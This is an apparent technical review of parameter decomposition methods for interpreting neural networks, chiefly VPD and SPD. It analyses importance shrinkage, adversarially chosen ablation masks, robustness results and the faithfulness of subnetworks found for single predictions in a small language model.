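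The coefficient of 0.1 is only an illustration. The SPD experiments used coefficients between 0.000005 and 0.003, but their errors are on a different scale, so the percentages don't apply to them directly. In the 100-feature model, though, raising the coefficient too far pushed the importances well below 1.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this shrinkage but doubt that it matters much. An importance of 0.95 allows a mask of 0.95 but doesn't require it, and the subcomponent itself keeps its full size. This is a good defence of the weights, but a weaker one of treating the importance values as amounts. In VPD's language model, using the importance values directly as masks gives a cross-entropy of 2.99, compared with 2.94 when every importance above zero is rounded up to 1. Small reductions also compound across successive matrices, so a signal that passes through four masks of 0.94 keeps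 only 78% of its size.

### Why the exponent falls during training

Using a small exponent from the start can cause problems near $g = 0$, despite its advantage in the table. With an exponent below 1, the penalty becomes infinitely steep as $g$ approaches zero, so a subcomponent whose importance has dropped to zero can stay there even if it is needed. With an exponent of 2, the penalty is flat at zero, so any subcomponent with some effect on the output keeps a positive importance. This makes early mistakes easy to correct, but it also leaves many small importances and shrinks the large ones.

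VPD therefore starts at 2 and lowers the exponent in a straight line:

$$p(t) = 2 - 1.6\,\frac{t}{t_{\max}} .$$

In the published run of 400,000 steps, the exponent $p$ falls to 1 at step 250,000 and ends at 0.4. Bushnaq and colleagues lowered it to approximate a count of the important subcomponents. This also weakens shrinkage, because a count penalizes importances of 0.9 and 1 equally. They also report that the number of subcomponents with importance above zero usually starts high and falls steadily during training, as one would expect from a penalty that at first cannot push importances all the way to zero.

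The adversarial masks should reduce shrinkage further. In the one-weight example, the most damaging permitted mask is $g$, which gives an error of $(1-g)^2$, three times the average error under random masks. With that error and an exponent of 0.4, the best importance value rises from 0.94 to 0.98.

### Contributions that came out too large

One SPD result has the opposite error, and Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain it. It concerns the toy models that compute $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for about 100 features with half as many neurons. The weights of these models don't have known correct columns, so the comparison uses each neuron's contribution to a feature. This is how strongly the neuron reads the feature, multiplied by how strongly it writes to that feature's output:

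$$(W_{U[i,:]}W_{\text{out}})\odot(W_{\text{in}}W_{E[:,i]}).$$

$W_E$ and $W_U$ are the fixed matrices that carry the features into and out of the network, and $\odot$ multiplies entries neuron by neuron. For the decomposition, one subcomponent replaces $W_{\text{in}}$.

The decomposition's contributions closely matched the target model's when the neurons were in one layer or spread over three. With two layers, they were systematically a little too large. Bushnaq and colleagues mention poor hyperparameters as a possible cause. The target model's contributions include interference between features, which a good component should leave out, so an exact match isn't ideal. The comparison also chooses subcomponents by largest contribution, which may bias the results upward. But both effects would apply to all three models.

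Shrunken importances may cause subcomponents to come out too large. If a subcomponent has an importance of 0.94, its mask averages 0.97, so the masked model is slightly too weak on average, and a larger subcomponent corrects this. In the one-weight example, the size that minimises the error under random masks is 1.03 for an importance of 0.94 and 1.12 for an importance of 0.77. The real excess should be smaller, because the requirement that the subcomponents add up to the target weights limits this growth.

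The L2 ratios fit this explanation. The two toy models that SPD decomposed with an exponent of 1 have ratios just below 1, and the two with an exponent of 2, which shrinks importances more for a given coefficient, have ratios above 1. This is weak evidence because the models also differ in size and in the penalty's coefficient. The one-layer and two-layer models had the same exponent and coefficient, yet only the two-layer model overshot. A simple test would be to compare the highest importance values in these two decompositions, since the explanation is wrong if the two-layer model's values are no lower.

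### Tests for lost weight

The L2 ratio is the most direct test, but it can only be used when the mechanisms are already known. It is also an average over columns, so a component that is 10% too small can offset one that is 10% too large. For a language model, whose mechanisms are not known, the available tests use the sum of the subcomponents instead.

VPD's training discourages leaving useful weight in the remainder, because the masks keep removing it. Bushnaq and colleagues still penalise the remainder's size, since reconstruction is never perfect. They also train the subcomponents only to match the target weights for the first 400 steps.

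At the end of the published run, the mean squared entry of the remainder was 0.0000024, so a typical entry was about 0.0015, or 5% of a typical weight if weights in the model are around 0.03. The loss multiplies the mean squared entry by ten million, so the remainder accounts for 24.0 of the final training loss of 24.62. Shrinking the remainder would have reduced the loss substantially, which suggests that much of what is left is weight that the subcomponents cannot represent.

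The query and key matrices are the obvious place to look for the remainder, because they have fewer subcomponents than rows. They contain a sixth of the decomposed weights, so if the whole remainder were in them, its typical entry there would be about 0.0038. A separate figure for each matrix would show whether it is, but a single average over all 24 matrices cannot.

Running the network with all masks at 1 and the remainder left out tests whether the missing weight matters. In this test, the cross-entropy of VPD's language model is only 0.01 above the target model's. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend raising the coefficient of the remainder penalty in steps of ten until this difference is negligible, and say that overshooting considerably is safe.

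APD's shrunken components would pass both tests, because they add up to $W$ with almost nothing left over. Neither test can detect weight that has moved from one component to another. Detecting it requires running the important components without the others, as Braun and colleagues did when they allowed only one component per input.

These tests also don't detect shrunken importances, since neither uses the importance values. To detect them, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest checking that at least some importances reach 1 on most inputs. If they don't, the importance penalty is probably too strong. The check has to accept values close to 1, because in the one-weight example the best importance is below 1 for any penalty, however weak. Importances shrink most for subcomponents with a small effect on the output, and the check can miss this if a few influential subcomponents keep importances near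 1.

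## Components that can be removed at random but not in chosen combinations

Suppose that on some input, component A raises a language model's score for one possible next token by 3, and component B lowers it by 3. A shift of 3 changes the token's odds by a factor of about 20. With masks $a$ and $b$, the two components together shift the score by $3(a-b)$.

| Test | $a$ | $b$ | Shift in the score |
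|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A removed | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Only B removed | 1 | 0 | 3 |

A test that removes everything unimportant at once checks only the second row. Both components can therefore count as unimportant, and the importance penalty is lowest when they do. But if someone later removes only A to change the model's behaviour elsewhere, there would be nothing to cancel B's effect on this input, and the prediction would change.

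Random masks detect the problem. If both components have importance 0, the typical (root-mean-square) shift is 1.2. Marking only A as important raises it to 1.7, because A's mask is then always 1 while B's still varies. The shift disappears only when both have importance 1, which is what SPD and VPD should assign.

### Why random masks miss the worst case

Random masks work less well when the damage comes from many small contributions. Suppose a network has 10,000 unimportant pieces, half of which add 0.01 to some output while the other half subtract 0.01. Both with all the pieces in place and with all of them removed, the contributions add up to zero. With masks $m_i$ and signs $s_i$, the error is

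$$E = 0.01\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} s_i\, m_i .$$

A mask drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the variance of $E$ is $10{,}000 \times 0.01^2/12 = 1/12$, and the typical error is 0.29. An adversary can keep the 5,000 positive pieces and remove the 5,000 negative ones, which gives an error of 50.

For $n$ pieces of size $\epsilon$, the typical error is $\epsilon\sqrt{n/12}$ and the worst is $\epsilon n/2$, so the worst is $\sqrt{3n}$ times the typical one. This factor is 2.4 for the cancelling pair and 173 for the 10,000 pieces. Drawing more random masks hardly helps, because the chance that a single draw produces an error of 5 or more is less than one in $10^{60}$.

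Random masks rarely remove every redundant piece at once. If any one of ten pieces can do a certain job, the output may get worse only when all ten masks are below 0.1, which happens in one of every $10^{10}$ random draws. The published VPD run had 400,000 training steps, each with 64 texts of 512 positions, or about $1.3 \times 10^{10}$ positions in all. Even if the ten pieces were relevant at every position, random masks would have produced this combination about once.

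### How VPD trains against an adversary

Bushnaq and colleagues report that random masks were enough for many toy models, but that several problems appeared when they moved to language models. They concluded that they had underestimated the importance of the worst case. In VPD, they added an adversary that adjusts the numbers $r$, which the paper calls sources, in the formula $m = g + (1-g)r$. The adversary also controls a source for the remainder of each matrix.

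The search method is projected gradient ascent. Each step moves the sources a little in the direction that increases the KL divergence from the target model's output, and any source that leaves the range from 0 to 1 goes back to the nearest end. A training step works as follows:

1. The target model processes a new batch of text, and the importance function predicts the importances.
2. VPD combines these importances with the sources left over from the previous batch, applies the resulting masks to a random selection of the 24 matrices, and measures the KL divergence.
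3. The adversary changes the sources by one step of Adam, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.01.
4. VPD repeats steps 2 and 3 once.
5. In a third pass, the sources move again to increase the divergence, while the subcomponents and the importance function move to reduce it.
6. The sources carry over to the next batch.

Every position in the batch has its own sources, about 1.3 billion numbers in total. The adversary has little chance to tailor its masks to each text, because the text at a position changes with every batch, and at this learning rate a source takes roughly 100 steps, or more than 30 batches, to move from 0 to 1. The adversary therefore mostly accumulates changes that do damage on many different texts.

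Bushnaq and colleagues point out that if the sources are reused, training could trap the adversary in a local maximum, where it would stop finding new weaknesses while the loss looked good. For evaluation, they therefore start with fresh sources on every batch and take more steps. They also use a single source per subcomponent for the whole batch, so this adversary controls only about 39,000 numbers.

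In the final evaluation, the divergence was 0.93 with fresh sources, compared with 0.57 for the persistent sources in training and 0.24 for random masks. The training loss alone would have made the decomposition look much more robust than it is.

### How much damage can the adversary do?

Bushnaq and colleagues then gave the adversary more steps on a batch of 128 texts with 512 positions each. The last column of the table converts the divergence $D$ into $e^D$, the geometric average of the factor by which the masks lower the probability of the tokens the target model predicts.

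| Adversarial steps | KL divergence | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 1.35 | 3.9 |
| 80 | 3.84 | 46 |
| 160 | 25.3 | $9 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 320 | 40.2 | $3 \times 10^{17}$ |

For comparison, a uniform guess over the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked model is much worse than uniform guessing. It must be giving extremely low probabilities to tokens that are likely under the target model.

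The decomposition thus fails the strict condition for mechanistic faithfulness, because some permitted masks destroy the output. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the decomposition somewhat robust to about 20 steps and clearly not robust to 160 or more. They judge text generated with the 20-step masks to be not entirely nonsensical.

Taking more steps may not move the sources further. The paper's training advice is to keep the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate near 2, which would mean a learning rate of 0.1 for 20 steps and about 0.006 for 320. If the table follows this rule, the later rows come from finer adjustment of the masks. Combinations that need such fine adjustment are harder to find by accident, so the later rows would be less worrying for everyday use than they appear.

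These figures are also only lower bounds on the worst case. A low divergence after 20 steps may mean that the decomposition is robust, or that the search was too weak to find the harmful masks.

### What changes without the adversary

To find out what the adversarial loss contributes, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition without it, using otherwise the same training configuration. They compared the cross-entropy of the two decompositions at different values of the source $r$, where $r = 0$ sets every mask to its importance value and $r = 1$ turns every subcomponent fully on. The adversarial loss helped most when $r$ was small.

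Suppose a decomposition spreads a mechanism evenly over 1,000 subcomponents that all have importance 0. Random masks leave about 50% of the mechanism in place, typically varying by only about 1 percentage point. If half the signal is enough for the later layers, the decomposition passes nearly every random test, even though removing all 1,000 subcomponents destroys the mechanism. An adversarial search would favor masks near zero. Whether this happened in the control run is uncertain, but it would explain why the difference was largest at small $r$.

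The control is good evidence that adversarial training matters, but it doesn't measure how much robustness the training adds against a thorough search. Measuring that would require running the same 20 to 320 adversarial steps on both decompositions.

A case study of one prediction shows how a weak test can mislead. After the text `<u,v`, the target model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, Goodfire optimised new importance values for that prompt alone. When the optimisation used the importance values themselves as masks, only 14 subcomponents remained. They predicted the bracket correctly under those masks but failed completely under adversarial ones.

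Pruning with an adversary left 162 subcomponents for a similar prediction two tokens earlier, after `<u`. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the target model assigns the bracket a probability of only 0.119 at that earlier position.

A better comparison concerns the attention output subcomponents that the larger graph for `<u,v` contains in the model's second layer. Goodfire removed them in three settings:

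| Where they were removed | Probability of the closing bracket afterwards |
|---|---|
| Target model | 0.015 |
| Pruned graph, adversarial masks | 0.021 |
| Pruned graph, importance values as masks | about 1.000 |

These subcomponents are clearly necessary in the target model. They also appear necessary in the adversarial test, but irrelevant in the test that uses importance values as masks. The last figure is also far above the original 0.547, so the pruned model gives the bracket a higher probability than the model it should explain. Pruning had probably removed subcomponents that lower this probability, so the prediction no longer needed all of the subcomponents that raise it.

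Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that older methods for finding subnetworks have the same weakness. Some of these methods also learn a mask, but they use it as the ablation instead of testing the range of ablations it is supposed to permit.

### SPD on transformers

Before VPD, Christensen and Smith applied SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). They gave the importance function its own small attention layer because a subcomponent can matter at one occurrence of a word but not at another, even if the activations at the two positions are the same.

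The first target was a toy model with two attention layers of one head each. Its input is a sequence of random tokens in which a special token occurs twice, once at a random position and once at the end. The model has to return the token that followed the first occurrence. The first layer marks that token as following the special token, and the second layer finds the marked token from the end of the sequence and copies it.

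SPD recovered this circuit using one subcomponent in each of the query, key and value matrices, except the second layer's value matrix, where it used 11. Christensen and Smith think this matrix needs more because it has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens. When they replaced the weights with the subcomponents, scaled by their importances, the reconstruction loss was only 0.0001.

This check is close to removing everything unimportant at once, as Christensen and Smith point out, so a cancelling pair would pass it. Their training loss also included the same reconstruction under importance masks. Bushnaq and colleagues later advised against relying on such a score, since training for it directly easily produces a near-perfect value without showing that the decomposition captures more of the model's computation. The loss also used random masks, which offer some protection, especially in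 such a small model.

The decomposed model's attention patterns differed more in the first layer, diverging from the original's by 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second. The first-layer difference could be harmless, because this task requires only one position in that layer to attend to the right place.

Their second target was GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They decomposed it on just two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. SPD found 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two were specific to Bryant's name and one to "Woods". Christensen and Smith suppressed their directions in the original weights, using

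$$W \leftarrow W - \sum_k (\hat u_k^\top W \hat v_k)\,\hat u_k \hat v_k^\top ,$$

where $\hat u_k$ and $\hat v_k$ are the subcomponent's two vectors scaled to length 1. This made the correct sport much less likely in the targeted sentence and left the other sentence largely unaffected. They also checked the suppression on 100 synthetic facts, to rule out an effect limited to one example.

The suppression shows that these directions matter to the original model, but not that the subcomponents with importance 0 can be removed in any combination, which the decomposition also claims. With only two sentences, the decomposition also has a lot of freedom. Christensen and Smith noticed that training could use the idle subcomponents to build a new, smaller circuit that the original model doesn't contain. To prevent this, they masked only a random selection of layers at a time, so that no subcomponent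 could depend on the others being in place. VPD uses a similar random selection.

Neither experiment tested reconstruction under adversarial masks, and Bushnaq and colleagues write that no earlier application of SPD had done so. It is therefore unknown how robust these decompositions are to such masks.

### Is full robustness too strict?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition shouldn't have to withstand every possible adversary. In theoretical models of computation in superposition, a network contains more circuits than neurons and uses only a few of them on any input. The idle circuits still disturb the output a little, but their disturbances have unrelated signs and mostly cancel, so it seems reasonable to call these circuits unimportant. But an adversary can keep the circuits that push the output up and remove those that push it down, as with the 10,000 pieces above. If a decomposition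 had to withstand this, all the idle circuits would count as important, and the description of the network would no longer be short.

The evaluation uses the same sources for a whole batch so that the adversary looks for systematic flaws, where one choice of masks does damage on many inputs, instead of fitting its masks to the noise on a single input.

The restriction makes a large difference in the example with 10,000 pieces. Suppose the signs vary independently between positions, and the adversary has to use one set of masks for all 65,536 positions of a batch. A standard estimate for random matrices then limits the typical error to about

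$$0.005\,\sqrt{n}\,\Big(1+\sqrt{n/N}\Big) \approx 0.7,$$

where $n = 10{,}000$ is the number of pieces and $N = 65{,}536$ the number of positions. An adversary with separate masks for each position would reach 50. If the signs were the same at every position, which would be a systematic flaw, the shared masks would still reach 50. Sharing the masks thus removes nearly all of the damage from independent noise and none of the damage from systematic flaws.

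But the large divergences in the robustness table already come from shared masks, so the noise argument is a weaker defence of VPD's result than it first appears. In the example, shared masks raise the typical error from 0.29 to at most 0.7, a factor of 2.4. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small error, so independent noise could raise it about sixfold, from VPD's 0.24 under random masks to about 1.4. That is close to the divergence after 40 steps, but far below 25 or 40.

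This comparison is rough because real disturbances are not independent between positions, the figure of 0.24 comes from masking only some of the matrices at a time, and a network with several layers can amplify an error in one layer until later layers no longer work normally. This amplification could explain why the divergence jumps between 80 and 160 steps, but the size of the jump suggests that the adversary found something more systematic than noise.

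Applying the masks that the adversary found on one batch, unchanged, to new texts could help to settle this. If the divergence stayed near 40, the flaw would be systematic. If it fell to around 1, the adversary would have fitted its masks to that batch, and the paper's defence would be much more convincing.

Bushnaq and colleagues accept that idle circuits are slightly involved in the output and that a description without them is not completely faithful. They still regard it as mostly faithful, because the missing parts would matter only for very particular ablations on very particular inputs. They think a much shorter description is usually worth the loss of faithfulness.

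### Which ablations would people actually perform?

Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which combinations of components people might realistically remove, and on which inputs people care about the result. If these are unlikely to include a harmful combination, the decomposition may be robust enough.

One example is an edit that erases some of a model's knowledge of biology by masking subcomponents that matter only in texts about biology. Such a mask is unlikely to match the random noise on an unrelated input, and if it did, the damage would be limited to that input.

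This is plausible when the side effects of the removed subcomponents are unrelated to the reason for choosing them. In the example with 10,000 pieces, removing 500 regardless of sign gives a typical error of about 0.22, but removing 500 whose effects all have the same sign gives an error of 5. Subcomponents that share a topic may well have similar side effects, such as making the same technical words slightly more likely everywhere. A realistic edit can therefore do more damage than a random ablation, even if it isn't meant to be adversarial.

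The criterion is harder to defend when an optimiser chooses what to remove. The optimiser that found the 14-subcomponent bracket graph was not set up to cause damage, yet it found a combination that gave the right answer for the wrong reasons. It did so by removing subcomponents rated important in the full decomposition, so the graph is not a direct failure of VPD's original importances. But it shows that the chance of finding a bad combination depends on the search method. Automated editing and pruning would make such searches common.

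Some results on realistic changes are encouraging. In three tests, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the model's MLP layers with reconstructions. They replaced all four layers and let errors pass from one to the next, replaced all four but gave each the input it would have received in the original model, and replaced one layer at a time. When they kept the subcomponents with importance above zero, VPD's reconstructions increased the cross-entropy by about 0.32 to 0.42 in all three tests.

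Transcoders trained on the final output were much less consistent. Those trained with the original inputs had an increase as low as 0.18 in the matching test, better than VPD, but increases of about 2.9 to 3.5 when errors could pass between layers. This supports the claim that VPD's subcomponents don't depend on one particular arrangement of the rest of the model. However, the three tests cover only a few fixed combinations, and none was chosen for the damage it might do.

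A more direct test of the practical criterion would use ablations that people might perform, such as removing all subcomponents for a topic, keeping only those for a topic, or combining the subcomponents important for one input with those important for another. One could report both the average and the worst results on unrelated text. Random masks are poor evidence about these cases, and a search over all permitted masks may be too pessimistic.

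Bushnaq and colleagues propose a similar improvement to training. They call their current adversary relatively primitive and suggest that it could focus on promising masks, such as those built from sums of subcomponents that are important on other inputs in the same batch. This would direct the search towards combinations that arise when someone joins explanations of several inputs. They expect that much higher robustness is achievable but have not yet shown it.

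The main robustness results so far come from the group that developed VPD, and there seems to be no independent evaluation with a different adversary. The group has released its code, so others could test the published decomposition without training a new one.

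## Good average scores that hide errors on single inputs

Cross-entropy and KL divergence are averages over many positions in many texts, but an analyst studying one prediction needs to know the error at that position. On average, VPD's decomposition of the language model does fairly well. Its cross-entropy is 2.84 with random masks and 2.99 with importance values as masks, compared with 2.71 for the target model.

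The target model reached the same two scores after 27% and 9% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues call these percentages "pretraining compute recovered". A percentage point doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of error, because the training curve flattens. A rise in the score from 2.71 to 2.72 lowers the percentage by 18 points, and so does a rise from 2.84 to 2.99. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million units that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. They caution that this comparison assumes the two target models had used their training compute about equally efficiently. Even with the same average score, the masked model and the early version of the target model may fail on entirely different tokens.

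### A few bad tokens or many slight errors

With importance values as masks, the cross-entropy is 0.28 above the target model's. Very different patterns of error would produce this average:

| Share of tokens affected | Increase at each | Factor by which the token's probability falls |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 16 |
| 4% | 7 | 1,100 |
| 2% | 14 | 1.2 million |

In the first row, every prediction is slightly off, while in the last row, the predictions are very wrong for about ten tokens in a text of 512 and exact for the rest.

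Errors can also cancel in the cross-entropy, because it depends only on the probability of the actual next token. If a masked model gives that token a higher probability than the target model does, its cross-entropy is lower, even though its predictions have changed. KL divergence compares the probabilities of all tokens and is never negative, so errors cannot cancel in it. In the final evaluation, the divergence under random masks was 0.24, while the cross-entropy rose by only 0.13, so some of the change in the predictions doesn't show up in the cross-entropy. The divergence would probably have been larger if the evaluation had masked all the matrices at once instead of a random selection.

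Because the divergence cannot be negative, its average limits how common large errors can be. If the average is 0.24, at most 24% of positions can have a divergence of 1 or more, and at most 4.8% can have 5 or more. That still allows 24 positions per text at which the masked model lowers the probabilities of likely tokens by a typical factor of 150.

VPD's loss gives some reason to expect many small errors rather than a few large ones. With the published coefficients, marking a subcomponent as important at one more position adds about 0.0003 to the loss if the subcomponent is rare and 0.002 if it is important almost everywhere. Training should therefore keep a subcomponent wherever removing it would raise the divergence by more than this penalty. An average of 0.24 could be the sum of hundreds of omissions, each with an effect smaller than the penalty. A divergence of 10 on a single token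 would need another explanation, such as omissions whose combined effect is much larger than the sum of their separate effects, or inaccurate importance values for that input.

### Right outputs from wrong intermediate steps

Bushnaq and colleagues also measured how far the masked model's hidden activations (its intermediate values) are from the target model's. The mean squared error was 0.41 with random masks and 0.85 with importance values as masks. It's hard to say whether these errors are large without knowing the typical squared size of the activations, but keeping only what the method rates as important disturbs them more than random ablation does.

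Training another decomposition with an extra loss for this error reduced it only from 0.41 to 0.33 under random masks. The extra loss is normally left out because matching the activations perfectly would mean reproducing the noise that idle mechanisms leave in them, which doesn't matter for the output.

This is a good reason not to demand a perfect match, but the same error could come from mistakes that cancel out. If one step comes out 20% too small and the next multiplies by 1.25 times the right amount, the output is exact even though both steps are wrong. An analyst who edits only one of them will get an effect of the wrong size. Christensen and Smith's toy transformer had almost perfect outputs, even though the attention patterns in its first layer differed noticeably from the original's.

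A more informative measurement would include only the intermediate values that matter to later computation. One could compare the dot products $V^\top x$ between the masked and target models, using only the subcomponents with high importance at each position. This would exclude noise that doesn't affect those dot products but still reveal compensating errors.

### How a method misjudges importance on one input

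APD estimates importance from gradients, which are misleading when attention is saturated, meaning that one position already receives nearly all of it. Attention converts scores into weights with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials. If one position has a score of 10, supplied entirely by one component, and the only other position has a score of 0, the first receives a weight of 0.99995.

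- The slope of the weight at this point is 0.000045, so the gradient estimate of the component's effect is 10 times that, or 0.00045.
- Removing the component would make the two scores equal and lower the weight to 0.5.

The gradient therefore underestimates the effect by a factor of about 1,100, and APD could easily leave such a component out of its top $k$. VPD doesn't choose subcomponents by gradient attribution, but Bushnaq and colleagues use gradients to draw the connections in their graphs of single predictions, and they acknowledge that connections through a saturated softmax appear too weak. A weak connection in such a graph is therefore poor evidence that one subcomponent doesn't influence another.

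SPD's importance function avoids gradient attribution, but it receives only one number per subcomponent, the dot product of $V$ with the incoming activations. That number is sometimes enough to judge importance. For example, one of the language model's subcomponents responds to verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", its dot product is 19.1 on the first "like", 12.7 on "do" and 2.9 on the second "like", which isn't a verb. VPD gives the subcomponent an importance of 1 on the two verbs and 0 on the second "like".

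The trouble starts if the dot product is the same in two contexts and the network needs the subcomponent in only one of them, because SPD's function then has to give both the same importance. Suppose the network needs the subcomponent in a share $s$ of these cases. With the one-weight example used earlier for shrinkage, a penalty coefficient of 0.1 and an exponent of 1, training minimises

$$s\,\frac{(1-g)^2}{3} + 0.1\,g ,$$

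and the best importance is $g = 1 - 0.15/s$, or zero if $s$ is below 0.15. If the network needs the subcomponent in half the cases, its importance is 0.7 in all of them. If the network needs it in one case out of ten, its importance is always 0. The average squared error is then only 0.033, although it is 0.33 in the cases that matter. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues already expected that larger models would need an importance function with more information, for instance the dot products of all subcomponents.

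VPD's importance function is about eight times the size of the target model and receives the activations at all 24 matrices. It also processes the text in both directions, so the importance at one position can depend on later words. This makes sense for attention, since a key subcomponent matters only if a later position attends to it.

With so much context, the function can distinguish cases that SPD's function cannot. But it is still a trained predictor and may be wrong on inputs unlike those common in its training data. Bushnaq and colleagues call its architecture relatively simple for the task and suspect that better designs would predict importance more accurately. They also note that it mostly sorts subcomponents into important and unimportant, although the subcomponents' real effects lie on a continuous scale.

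### How importance values can give away the answer

A large importance function makes it easy to get good reconstruction with importance values as masks. The function can compute what the target model will predict from the activations it receives from the end of that model. Suppose one subcomponent raises the score of "her" by 5 and another raises the score of "his" by 5. Masks of 0.9 and 0.3 would put "her" ahead by 3, which makes it 20 times as likely as "his". If these are the target model's odds, the reconstruction is perfect, regardless of how the target model arrived at them.

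Random masks stop this trick from working. An importance of 0.3 allows any mask from 0.3 to 1, so the average lead of "her" falls from 3 to 1.5. An adversary would set the mask for "her" to 0.9 and the mask for "his" to 1, which puts "his" ahead by 0.5. The importance function can no longer control the output probabilities with fractional importances. It can still assign 1 to some subcomponents and 0 to others, but the output stays right only if those assigned 0 have no effect in any combination.

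Bushnaq and colleagues didn't train VPD with importance values as masks, so its score of 2.99 is still a fair measurement.

### Finding the subcomponents behind one prediction

On a short prompt, hundreds of subcomponents can be important, and many of them serve predictions other than the one under study. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search for a smaller set for each prediction:

1. They run the importance function on the prompt and list every subcomponent with an importance above zero at each position.
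2. They replace the function's outputs with freely adjustable numbers, one for each listed subcomponent and position. The subcomponents themselves stay fixed.
3. They adjust these numbers to make the correct next token likely, while a penalty pushes them towards zero. Random and adversarial masks have equal weight in this search.
4. The subcomponents whose importance is still above zero become the nodes of a graph, and gradient attributions supply the connections.

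For comparison, they repeated the search with the importance values themselves as masks. In "The princess lost her crown", the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The search with an adversary kept 150 subcomponents and the one without kept six:

| Masks used for testing | "her" with 150 subcomponents | "her" with 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Importance values | 1.000 | 0.895 |
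| Random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

A search that used only random masks kept 14 subcomponents, but with those subcomponents the probability of "her" under adversarial masks was again below 0.0005.

The six subcomponents are easy to interpret. Four carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and two respond to the verb by making a pronoun more likely. They also affect the target model, whose top prediction changes to "his" when one of the first four is removed. The six correspond almost exactly to the most influential subcomponents in the two strongest pathways of the larger graph. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the small graph mainly lacks the mechanisms that suppress other predictions.

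Its success also depends on which masks the test uses. On "The lady lost her crown", the same six components still predict "her" when their importance values are used as masks, but with random masks the probability of "her" is only 0.275.

In the bracket example, the small graph also misses part of the route. For the closing bracket after `<u,v`, the search with an adversary kept 158 subcomponents, compared with 14 in the small graph. The main path that Bushnaq and colleagues trace through the small graph goes from the first layer directly to the third layer's attention. In the larger graph, the second layer's attention first brings forward information about the open bracket, which helps the third layer attend to the bracket. The target model relies on both steps. Removing the second layer's part nearly eliminates the prediction, and removing the third layer's part lowers the correct bracket's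 probability from 0.547 to 0.02. In the latter case, the model still predicts a closing bracket, but the probability of a round one rises from 0.079 to 0.279.

The larger graphs overstate the probability of the correct word. With importance values as masks, the 150 subcomponents give "her" a probability close to 1, whereas the target model gives it 0.586. This lowers the cross-entropy at that position by 0.53, which looks like an improvement, but the KL divergence from the target model is about 2.5 or more. The search rewards a high probability for the correct word, so keeping subcomponents that favour other words does not improve its score.

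Bushnaq and colleagues treat scores above the target model's as further evidence that graphs found without an adversary are unfaithful. But the adversarial graph also scores above the target model under these masks, so the search objective must be partly responsible. They describe a variant of the objective that matches all of the target model's probabilities at the chosen position, which would no longer reward a graph for outscoring the target model.

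### Are other subnetwork methods unfaithful?

Bushnaq and colleagues infer from these examples that subnetworks found by masking without an adversary are probably unfaithful in general, which would affect much of the research on subnetworks.

The inference is plausible because a search that favors using few parts and tests only one configuration will drop any part that configuration doesn't need, whatever the parts are. But the supporting experiments use VPD's own subcomponents on a handful of prompts, and three differences make it uncertain how far the result generalizes.

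First, the penalties differed in strength. In the pronoun example, the penalty coefficient was 1.0 without an adversary and 0.09 with one, while the total weight on reconstruction was the same. This elevenfold difference may explain some of the gap between the six subcomponents kept without an adversary and the 150 kept with one. The bracket example is a better comparison because its coefficients were closer, at 0.1 without an adversary and 0.05 with one. For the earlier prediction after `<u`, the adversarial search used 0.1 and still kept 162 subcomponents, so the stronger penalty is unlikely to explain why only 14 remained without an adversary.

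Other methods also often learn one mask for a whole set of inputs, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out. Such a mask cannot exploit the quirks of a single prompt as easily, though it could still exploit something all the inputs share.

A researcher may claim only that a subnetwork is sufficient for a task under one stated ablation. The six pronoun subcomponents meet that standard, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the rest of the network is not involved. The criticism is therefore convincing against claims that a subnetwork is a complete account. It doesn't show how badly any particular published subnetwork fails, which researchers could measure by running the same adversary on some well-known ones.

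### Testing two explanations together

If the important components are $S_1$ on input $x_1$ and $S_2$ on input $x_2$, one can run both inputs with everything in either set and check that

$$f(x_1|S_1) \approx f(x_1|S_1\cup S_2) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x_2|S_2) \approx f(x_2|S_1\cup S_2).$$

Here $f(x|S)$ is the output on $x$ when only the components in $S$ are in place. A decomposition can have no error on either input alone and still fail this test. For example, the four-piece identity map turns the input $(1, 0)$ into $(1.5, 0.5)$ when the pieces for 0 and 45 degrees are both in place. The split into a horizontal and a vertical piece passes for every pair of inputs.

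In the language model, "The princess lost her crown" and "The prince lost his crown" would make a good first pair. The adversarial search kept 150 subcomponents for one and 160 for the other, with 95 shared at the same positions, so the combined set has 215. With this combined set, the model should still predict "her" after "The princess lost" and "his" after "The prince lost".

Combining the small graphs would be a harder test. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the six subcomponents selected for the prince prompt also make the model predict "his" on the princess prompt. A combined set would therefore contain one pathway for "her" and another for "his", both of which respond to the princess prompt, and it isn't clear which word the model would predict.

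One could combine the explanations of two inputs, then four, then eight, and record the worst result as well as the average. This test requires no search for harmful masks, and it checks something analysts want to do. It becomes easy again once the combined set includes nearly all subcomponents, because they perform almost as well as the target model when all masks are 1. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough for explanations to be combined this way.

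### Looking for faults on single inputs

The adversarial evaluation uses the same mask settings for a whole batch, so it can easily miss a fault on one input. For example, if removing component A while keeping component B raises the divergence by 20 at one position out of 65,536, the batch average rises by only 0.0003. Finding this combination therefore barely improves the adversary's objective. If keeping A does slightly more damage than removing it at most other positions, the adversary will move A's mask toward keeping it.

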